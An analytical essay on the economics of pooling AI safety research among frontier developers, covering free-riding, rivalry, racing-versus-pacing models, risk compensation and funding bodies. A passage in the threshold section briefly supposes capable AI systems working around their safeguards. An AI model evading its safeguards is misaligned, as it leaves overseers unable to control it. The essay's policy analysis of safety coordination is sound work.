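In the synergy example, successive contributions are worth 2, 2.67, 3.56, 4.74 and 6.32 to each of five developers, and each contribution costs 3. The table shows how rivalry affects that pool.

| θ | Other contributors needed | Tipping point | Payoff to each developer in a full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 16.28 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.63 | 10.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.95 | 6.64 |
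| 0.6 | Contributing never pays | None | 4.71 |

When θ is above about 0.53, even the fifth contribution is worth less to its contributor than it costs, so developers would withdraw from a full pool. Until θ reaches about 0.84, all five would still prefer a full pool to an empty one, so they are back in the prisoner's dilemma despite the synergy. Above that, they would rather have no pool, although their customers might want one.

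### How much does a rival's gain cost?

The answer depends on how easily customers can switch developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that sell competing products built on one provider's language model. These firms are not frontier developers, but the paper's model of demand could describe any companies with similar products.

Let γ measure how similar the products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A firm whose costs fall alone takes sales from its rivals. If everyone's costs fall together, nobody takes sales that way, and competition passes part of the saving on to customers. For *N* firms and small savings, Tsoy's profit equation implies

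θ = γ(*N* − 1) / (2 + γ(*N* − 2)).

When product similarity (γ) is 0.2, five firms have a θ of 0.31, which raises the critical mass by one. When γ is 0.5, their θ is 0.57 and the full pool unravels. Two firms with the same γ of 0.5 would have a θ of only 0.25. Adding developers reduces each one's commercial gain from shared research, although it doesn't dilute the research itself.

This fits safety work that saves a company money, for example by preventing mistakes for which it has to compensate customers, but not work that prevents a disaster that would hurt every developer. If one company's accident led to restrictions on the whole industry, its rivals would benefit if it were safer, and θ would be negative. At θ = −0.5, the first contribution in the synergy example is worth 3 to its contributor, which just covers the cost. Below that, a developer would contribute even if no one else had.

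Developers therefore have the least competitive reason to hide research on shared disasters, which also earns them the least from customers. Hostility could still prevent sharing if a company dislikes helping a rival even when it loses nothing. Felstead argues that collaboration can reduce hostility between labs.

### Sharing results and agreeing on spending

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary industrial research. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, consider two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's unit costs, and a fraction *s* of that saving spills over to the other firm for free.

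With identical products and two firms, a rival's research increases a firm's output only if *s* is above one half, meaning that more than half of the rival's saving reaches the firm. The formula above gives a θ of 0.5 in this case, so a saving for the rival harms the firm half as much as an equal saving of its own helps it.

The same threshold applies if the firms set their research levels together to maximise joint profit but still compete for customers. When *s* is above one half, they do more research than they would separately, because each firm's research benefits the other. When *s* is below one half, they do less, because each firm's research mainly takes business from the other.

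For one illustrative set of demand and cost figures, each firm's research comes to

10(2 − *s*) / (9 − (2 − *s*)(1 + *s*))

when they decide separately, and

10(1 + *s*) / (9 − (1 + *s*)²)

when they agree.

| Spillover *s* | Research per firm, deciding separately | Fall in unit cost | Research per firm, by agreement | Fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 3.16 | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
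| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 5.63 |

Suppose the firms start sharing most of their results, so that *s* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but still choose their research budgets separately. Each then does a third less research, which saves money, but unit costs fall by exactly as much as before. If the firms also agree on how much research to do, unit costs fall by 5.63.

This is a good reason for a safety pool to make members promise new work as well as access to what they already have. Members free-ride here by budgeting less for research, which is harder to see than a refusal to share.

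In an erratum with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) say that basic research spills over more than work on a specific product, and that members of a joint project learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them. With fully integrated laboratories, *s* would reach 1. Suzumura (1992), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers*, found that when spillovers are large enough, even firms that cooperate do less research than society needs.

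### Safety work that improves the product

The analysis so far assumes that a developer that does the research also shares it, but a company can often keep its research secret. Suppose a method for making models more reliable costs 3 to develop and is worth 4 to any developer that has it, because customers prefer reliable models. With θ at 0.3, a company that develops the method and keeps it secret gains 1. If it publishes, its rivals' gains reduce its payoff by 1.2, leaving it 0.2 worse off than if it had done nothing.

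The commercial value of safety research gives companies a reason both to do it and to hide it. Tsoy finds the incentive to do it among firms that use a language model. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains partly at the others' expense.

If only members can use the pool, rivalry can give companies a reason to join. In the synergy example with θ at 0.6, each member of a full pool gets 4.71. A company that left would gain nothing from the pool while its four rivals gained 12.96 each, so its payoff would be −7.78. Members would therefore stay. With θ at 1, members get −3 each and a company that leaves gets −12.96, so companies could remain in a pool that none of them wants.

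### Could shared safety research make AI more dangerous?

Even if developers share safety research, they might use the results to take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. In the classic example, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

In a simple example, a developer chooses how much capability *C* to add and avoids a disaster with probability e^(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is the amount of safety knowledge. Its payoff is *C* + 1 if it avoids a disaster and 0 otherwise, so adding nothing gives it a payoff of 1. Its expected payoff is highest when *C* = *S* − 1.

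When *S* is 1, the developer adds no capability and is perfectly safe. When *S* is 2, it adds 1 unit and has a 61 percent chance of avoiding disaster. When *S* is 4, it adds 3 units and the chance falls to 47 percent. Safety research has made disaster more likely because the developer now takes on a project that would otherwise have been too risky. But if nobody knows how to add more than 3 units, further safety research only lowers the risk, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 78 percent when *S* reaches 12.

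Competition can add to the problem. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the organisation Modeling Cooperation, describes a hypothetical breakthrough, known to every company, that makes many AI systems easier to align. A few years later, the systems companies deploy are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to try to build something more powerful than its rivals' systems. The post introduces an interactive version of a model by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022).

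In that model, small improvements in safety may have no effect on total risk, while large ones reduce it. Once companies have pushed performance as far as they practically can, they can use an improvement only to become safer. Oddly, safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, because they are already at that limit. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely that an improvement would raise total risk, since this requires restrictive assumptions.

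Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers for whom the objection has less force. A "rushed reasonable developer" wants to be safe but has little time. It adopts the measures that reduce risk most for the burden they impose, so making measures less burdensome lets it reduce risk further. The same can hold at a less cautious company whose managers will accept safety measures up to a fixed burden. If that limit doesn't change, a shared test suite or training method lets the safety team do more within it.

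The disagreement is largely about what limits a developer's speed. Safer methods can lead a developer to speed up if fear of a disaster is holding it back, but not if it is already going as fast as its chips and staff allow. Which limit applies probably varies between frontier developers, and it may change for a single company as its models become more dangerous.

Shared research might also prevent the small, visible accidents that persuade companies and governments to take precautions. That is a reason to publish incident records along with the fixes rather than withhold the fixes, because nobody can count on the next accident being small.

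### When safety advances faster

Falling behind is dangerous only if safety knowledge lags capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a simple model by Joe Carlsmith based on this idea. In the model, an AI system is safe as long as the capability frontier stays within the "safety range", the level of capability that a developer can handle safely. Research extends the safety range and restraint keeps the frontier inside it, but racing leaves less time for the research.

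In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a similar idea as a game between two profit-maximising firms. They wrote it in September 2026, the month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capabilities development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms would slow down without a government making them.

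At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is also between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate

e^(α*A* − β*B*),

where α is larger than β. The ratio β/α plays the same role as θ, since it measures how much a rival's progress costs compared with what one's own progress brings.

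Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance together at speed *g*, which carries no risk. If one firm is slightly ahead, it waits for the other to catch up.

When the risk above the threshold is a constant hazard λ, two cutoffs determine which of these is an equilibrium.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is. A firm that races gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than one that paces. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which outweighs a hazard smaller than this.
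- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Against a rival that always races, a firm that slows down gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, and the hazard is now large enough to make a temporary slowdown worthwhile.
- Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Speed of safety progress *g* | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
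|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.90 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Pacing |

Between the cutoffs, the firms have a coordination problem like the stag hunt. At *g* = 0.5 and with the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, each firm's payoff is 16 percent higher if both pace than if both race. But neither firm can achieve this by slowing down alone. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so it exists only because each firm is worse off when its rival makes progress.

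This is the opposite of what the objection predicts. When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, which by itself would encourage firms to race. But it also lets a firm go faster without taking any risk, so the firm gives up less by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large as the first, provided the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate.

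However, faster safety progress does not guarantee that firms will stop racing. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the rise is slow enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when *g* is almost 1. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.5 does not help two firms that are already racing and expect to continue, because they stay above the threshold and face the same hazard as before.

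The model also takes *g* as given, so it describes the effects of faster safety progress but not who pays for it. Its formulas still give some idea of what a firm would be willing to pay. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases a pacing firm's payoff by about 4 percent, and its rival gains the same without paying. A racing firm gains nothing unless the change ends the race. Developers may therefore put little into a pool while they expect to race, even though a well-funded pool could help them stop racing.

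### Seeing what rivals are building

Pacing works only if a firm can see when its rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between reaching a new capability internally and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond.

Faster safety research makes secrecy less of a problem. In the example with *g* = 0.5, pacing can survive only if the delay is at most about 0.61 times as long as a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At *g* = 0.3, the limit is about 0.12. Above *g* = 0.55, pacing can survive any delay.

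Shared evaluation tools could also help by showing how capable unreleased models are. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could do this. Rivals would have to see the results, though, and companies may be more willing to share a test than their scores on it.

This model implausibly implies that a follower racing to catch up does no harm, because only the more capable firm creates risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Weaker developers might therefore use any time saved by pooled research to try to catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more hopeful about some races between states. In their model, a trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it draws level with the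 leader, as long as hostility is moderate or the trailing state is fairly weak.

### How much of the gain do developers give back?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies risk compensation in a model where three labs each decide what share of their computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

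A lab slows down only if another month of delay removes enough risk, which Gan measures as cumulative hazard, the total risk that builds up over the period. In the main scenario, a racing lab finds another month worthwhile only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. About 0.075 of this comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from each lab considering only its own third of the risk that its speed creates, and the rest from impatience. If the labs chose a common speed to maximise their joint payoff, a reduction of only 0.0025 would be enough. They would then take 69 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

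Gan separates three policies that people easily confuse. Labs could publish their capability findings, publish their safety findings, or accept a rule on how much computing power goes to safety.

If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would in theory slow to the common speed. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would increase the danger at every lab, so each would take the full risk into account. In practice, labs would publish some findings late and keep others private, and foreign rivals would read whatever was published. We can infer little from this result about a pool that contains only safety research, because the labs would still be competing on everything else.

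Gan tests a rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. Racing labs respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, all the computing power they have left. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 percent.

The paper has no separate simulation of publishing safety findings. Its closest calculations vary how much knowledge a month of safety research produces at every lab, an amount that might rise if the labs stopped repeating each other's work.

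| Productivity of safety research | Computing power racing labs put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe if that share stayed at 50% | Actual chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 32% | 44% |

Above the starting level of 1, labs in this model speed up as safety research improves, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. This risk compensation leaves at least 66 percent of the benefit.

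When productivity rises from 0.75 to 1 in the first two rows, the labs slow down, and risk falls by more than it would have if their speed had not changed. The objection leaves out this effect. Better safety research at first makes each month of waiting more useful, but eventually it removes so much of the danger that there is less left for waiting to reduce. This shift helps to reconcile Gan's results with those of Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model better safety research always favours pacing.

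These percentages are not forecasts, and the direction of the effects is more credible than their size. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of the contest would produce that share.

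In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 44 percent, while having all labs adopt the same slow speed lowers it to 6 percent without any improvement in research. A lab that adopts the slow speed alone achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Gan also notes that the White House accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

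### Do developers spend less themselves?

Gan's model fixes the labs' safety spending, so it cannot show whether labs would spend less when others provide more. Tsoy's model can, because the provider trains its language model on safety data and the firms that use it can add their own safety data. Tsoy considers everyday failures that cost the firms money, such as toxic answers or unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophic risks.

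Let *k*_m be the amount of safety data a firm would want in total, and let *n* be the amount the provider supplies. The provider's data is less relevant to each firm's task, so it is worth only *n*^ρ to the firm, with ρ between 0 and 1. The firm then adds

*k*∗ = max(0, *k*_m − *n*^ρ).

Suppose *k*_m is 100 and ρ is one half. If the provider supplies 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 to each firm, and each firm adds 50 of its own. If the provider supplies 6,400, they are worth 80, and each firm adds 20. The total is 100 in both cases, so the extra 3,900 examples save the firms money without making their products safer. The products become safer only when the provider supplies more than 10,000 examples, because the firms' own contributions have by then fallen to zero.

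This is a stronger offset than Gan's, but it never makes the products less safe. A small pool of ordinary safety data could replace data that developers would have bought anyway, while a large pool, or one with data they would never have bought, would add to what they have. The offset also depends on shared and private data being substitutes. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both joint and private research, and finds that sharing information makes both kinds more productive, so that they reinforce each other. A shared test suite might work like this, since a company that can measure a problem has more reason to spend money on fixing it.

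Tsoy's provider may also invest too little, because it bargains with each firm over fees after it has paid for the data. If it captures half of the gain through subscriptions, ρ is one half, and the firms are also adding data, it supplies a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. All the firms would be willing to pay for more, but they can't do so together because each bargains separately. An organisation that built safety tools before selling them to developers would have the same problem. Developers could avoid it by agreeing on the payments before the work begins, and the agreement could also require them to maintain their own safety budgets.

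## Where else does the analogy to frontier developers fail?

An agreement to maintain safety budgets works only if the companies notice when one of them breaks it and can respond. Five developers that know each other are much better placed to do this than the large, anonymous populations in many of the models.

### A few companies that know each other

Players in the large-population models mostly copy whoever is doing well. A frontier developer can also work out whether the pool would fail without it. If so, it may have a reason to stay that hardly any member of a large population has. Developers can bargain over who contributes, and they remember which developers failed to contribute in the past.

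Small numbers also make some threats more credible. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett argues that a threat deters free-riding only if it is severe and credible. A threat is credible if those who make it would be better off carrying it out than not.

Barrett writes about countries, but the linear game has the same problem. With two developers, a lone contributor loses 1, so if one developer stops contributing, the other will stop too. With five, the four that remain after one stops still get 5 each. If they closed the pool, they would get nothing, so the free-rider has little reason to fear that they will. A threat to suspend the pool for one round is more believable, because if it brings the fifth developer back, the other four each give up 5 once and gain 2 in every later round.

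If only members can use the pool, the four can punish the free-rider with less harm to themselves by excluding it, because they lose only its contribution.

Differences in size also matter. Barrett points out that one party may supply a public good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded the research behind both polio vaccines, which the rest of the world could then use. Blomquist and colleagues apply Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to states with enough resources and self-interest to pay for AI safety whatever others do. The largest developers could be in the same position.

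Suppose each unit of research costs 3 and halves the chance that a safety problem stays unsolved. A solution is worth 28 to the largest developer and 10 to each of the other four. The largest developer pays for three units, because they are worth 14, 7 and 3.5 to it, while a fourth would be worth only 1.75. Each of the others would pay for one unit if nobody else paid for any, but because the largest developer pays for three, they pay for none. Varian derives this pattern in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for efforts that add up, where the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything. The problem has an 88 percent chance of being solved. A fourth unit would cost 3 and be worth 4.25 to the five developers together, so the group does slightly too little research.

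The largest developer may also refuse to pay if its rivals are nearly as keen on a solution. If a solution were worth 14 to each rival, one of them would pay for two units rather than go without. The largest developer would then get 21 by publicly committing to pay nothing, compared with 15.5 by paying for three units itself, and the chance of a solution would fall to 75 percent. One unusually keen developer therefore helps more than several that are each waiting for another to pay.

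### When only the best or the worst effort counts

In most of the models, the benefit depends on the number of contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a cure and one success is enough. For a weakest-link good, only the smallest counts, as when enemies attack a city wall at its lowest point.

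Free-riding is less of a problem with weakest-link goods. A party that does less than the others lowers the result for everyone, including itself, so each has a reason to match the rest. Varian shows that identical parties can then reach the level they would have chosen together, although everyone doing nothing is also stable, as in the stag hunt. With best-shot goods, a second effort adds nothing unless it is better than the first, so each party would rather someone else did the work.

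Hirshleifer concluded that groups undersupply weakest-link goods less than goods for which contributions add up, and best-shot goods more. In Varian's model, best-shot goods do no worse than additive ones, because the party that wants the good most supplies all of it in both cases. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Their results strongly supported the theory that free-riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

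Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, applies Barrett's categories to a future in which governments lead AI development. Grace says technical problems, such as keeping control of a superhuman system, need a "single best effort", like defence against asteroids. Without a race, some government would probably make a serious attempt to solve them. Governments would also have to refrain from using such a system to grab its benefits for their own countries. This requires "mutual restraint", which is harder to arrange.

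If one good solution is enough, pooled research lacks the increasing returns that turn free-riding into a coordination problem, and developers again face something like the snowdrift game. But a second attempt still has some value, because nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. Cornes's *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of a range, with "better-shot" and "weaker-link" goods in between. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation in both milder cases.

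### Producing a method is not using it

Both rules can apply to the same problem, as they do with polio. One charity could pay for the vaccines, but the disease will disappear only if every country uses them. Similarly, one developer may find a method that makes AI safer, but the risk to everyone also depends on whether other developers adopt it.

Suppose a disaster at any of five developers would harm them all. Four each have a 2 percent chance of causing one, and the fifth, which is less careful, has a 10 percent chance. A new method would cut any developer's risk by three quarters. The table assumes the risks are independent.

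| Who adopts the method | Risk at each of the four | Risk at the fifth | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | 10% | 17.0% |
| The four careful developers | 0.5% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Only the fifth | 2% | 2.5% | 10.1% |
| All five | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.4% |

The method does more good at the one careless developer than at the four careful ones. Even if the four eliminated their own risk, the total risk would still be 10 percent. A pool could therefore overcome free-riding on research and still leave most of the danger.

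Using a free method still has drawbacks. It may take computing power, delay a release or make a model less useful to customers, and engineers may have to adapt it. Wen and colleagues had trouble transferring a method to Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that adaptation can fail. The AI Security Institute warns in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that methods that work on current models may stop working on later ones, so developers may have to adapt the same method repeatedly.

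The careful developers could pay the careless one to adopt the method. Suppose a disaster would cost each developer 100, and the fifth developer's models are so different that adapting the method would cost it 10. Once the other four have adopted the method, the fifth's adoption lowers the total risk by 7.35 percentage points, which is worth 7.35 to every developer. The fifth won't spend 10 to gain 7.35, but any one of the other four would gain by covering the 2.65 shortfall.

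The Montreal Protocol used payments as well as trade restrictions. From 1990 it compensated developing countries for the extra cost of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. AI companies could copy the payments more easily than the trade restrictions, but a developer might exaggerate its costs, or put off precautions it would otherwise have taken, in the hope that somebody will pay for them.

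Courts offer another solution. Varian finds that for weakest-link goods, making parties pay for any harm they cause is generally not enough to get everyone to take the right amount of care. A negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less care than a set standard, can achieve this. Published safety methods could help a court decide what a careful developer would have done.

Getting every developer to adopt a safety method is harder when there are more of them. If each has a 10 percent chance of refusing a method, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 41 percent with five developers and 88 percent with 20. New developers are not far behind the frontier. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.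 The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

However, a pool can make its methods easier to adopt by releasing working software instead of a paper. Developers also don't need a subsidy to adopt a method that customers value.

### Does adequate safety have a threshold?

In the threshold games, a pool becomes useful after a known number of contributions. Safety itself may also have a threshold, a level of knowledge below which advanced AI stays dangerous however much work has gone into making it safe. Nobody knows whether that threshold exists or where it is.

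Smallpox eradication had such a threshold. Controlling the disease saved lives, but no country could stop vaccinating until the disease was gone from every country. According to Barrett, about $100 million in international assistance over roughly ten years led to benefits of about $1.35 billion a year.

AI safety would be similar if a sufficiently capable system could exploit any flaw left in its safeguards, like the attacker in the example with ten flaws. Partial safeguards would then only postpone a disaster. A threshold is also plausible if current methods are a dead end. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that fundamental breakthroughs in AI could change which safety approaches are useful, and that nobody yet knows which will last.

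The same announcement gives a reason to think the benefits are gradual. OpenAI favours releasing more capable models step by step while strengthening safeguards, because problems then appear early and the company learns what works. This makes sense only if partial safeguards are useful. Even safeguards that only postpone a disaster have some value if researchers use the extra time.

Both arguments can be right about different risks. For ordinary failures that each do separate damage, such as bad advice or careless mistakes by coding agents, the benefit probably grows gradually. The case for a threshold is stronger for systems that might work around their safeguards, but it still depends on assumptions about how capable those systems will be.

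A developer's decision to contribute depends more on how many contributions it thinks success requires than on the actual number. Suppose success is worth 10 to each of five developers, a contribution costs 3, and the developers think the problem is hard. They put the probability that success takes exactly one, two, three, four or five contributions at 5, 10, 20, 25 and 40 percent. Successive contributions are then worth 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 and 4 to each developer. If all five contribute, none gains by withdrawing, because the fifth contribution is worth more than it costs. If they instead think the problem is easy and reverse these probabilities, the first contribution is worth 4 and the second only 2.5, so one developer contributes and four free-ride.

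Pessimism about a safety problem can therefore produce increasing returns, and optimism can produce diminishing ones. Pessimism doesn't make the pool easy to start, though, because pessimists see little value in contributing first. Developers who disagree about how hard the problem is will also disagree about whether they face a coordination problem.

Developers could avoid much of this problem by pooling money for projects whose cost they know, even if the final goal remains uncertain. Barrett observes that goods with a definite finishing point are usually easier to supply than goods that come in small increments. European countries jointly built the CERN physics laboratory, although building it alone would probably not have been worthwhile for any one of them. A large test facility for AI would suit this approach better than a general promise to make AI safe.

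### Does outside money start a pool or replace one?

Most of the games leave out governments and charities, which already pay for a good deal of safety research. In the example where each unit of research halves the chance of failure, a charity that paid for three units would save the largest developer 9 but add no research, because that developer would have paid for those units anyway. Only a fourth unit would add to the total. With synergy, by contrast, outside money for the first contributions can lead developers to add their own.

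The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in 2025, looks at first like a successful attempt to start a pool. In its first round it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, along with charities and public bodies in several countries.

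OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, or about a fifth. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government press release from February 2026, lists both companies as the latest to join an existing programme. By then the institute had found and checked suitable projects, so OpenAI's money could pay for more of them without any new organisation. In this case public money probably made it easier for a company to contribute.

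But the arrangement is not yet self-sustaining. The press release promised a second round for summer 2026, but the project's website later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

Some of the people behind the project have since moved to a new research organisation, Resolution, whose founders come from the institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the whole first round of the Alignment Project was worth about $36 million, so one charitable funder has promised one organisation more than four times as much.

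Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant to Resolution the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Resolution wants to bring rigorous alignment research closer to an even footing with the frontier labs and plans to give some of the money to outside researchers and shared infrastructure. It also hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results, so Coefficient Giving may be paying the early costs of work that others will later support. For now, Coefficient Giving is the only funder, and developers can use whatever Resolution publishes without paying.

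Whether such grants replace developers' own spending depends on what they pay for. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can explore theories that don't fit a company's plans. If so, outside money mostly pays for work that developers would not have done. OpenAI has an interest in describing its grant this way, but this division of work is plausible for subjects such as complexity theory, which the Alignment Project supports. It is less convincing for test suites, which companies need anyway.

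Public money has also attracted non-cash contributions. Under a plan published in October 2026, the UK government will spend £100 million on a laboratory working on AI and biosecurity. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits and technical support, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Both companies will also give the laboratory access to relevant models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, especially if they have spare capacity. But access to unreleased or restricted models may be worth more to researchers than the same amount of cash.

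None of this shows what developers would have spent without outside help. A funder could learn more by asking developers for their safety budgets before and after a grant. It could also match only spending above the previous year's level, so that a company could not collect public money for work it was already doing.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

A published safety method can help people who want to cause harm. Instructions for getting past the safeguards on several companies' models would help developers fix those safeguards, but they would help attackers before the fixes were made. A detailed test of whether a model can assist with biological weapons may show attackers which questions to ask. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research makes models more capable. For example, a better understanding of how a model works can help people both oversee it and improve it.

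Developers have good reason to share some safety findings only with members that can keep them secure, which also discourages free-riding. This weakens the case for treating all safety research as a public good.

However, the careless developer in the example with five companies most needs to know about a dangerous flaw, and the others would be least willing to trust it. Excluding it would protect the information but leave the largest source of risk unchanged, while admitting it may raise the chance of a leak.

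Developers can sometimes share the repair without describing the attack. Blomquist and colleagues consider monitoring software, incident-handling procedures and shutdown methods among the easiest measures to separate from advances in capability, so developers could publish much of this work. For more sensitive findings, Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that disclose only what each recipient needs. For instance, a government institute could tell a developer outside the pool that its model has a flaw and test the repair without explaining how to exploit the same flaw elsewhere.

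An intermediary could also check whether a finding is dangerous enough to justify secrecy. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold research, and outsiders can't judge a claim about danger without seeing the evidence.
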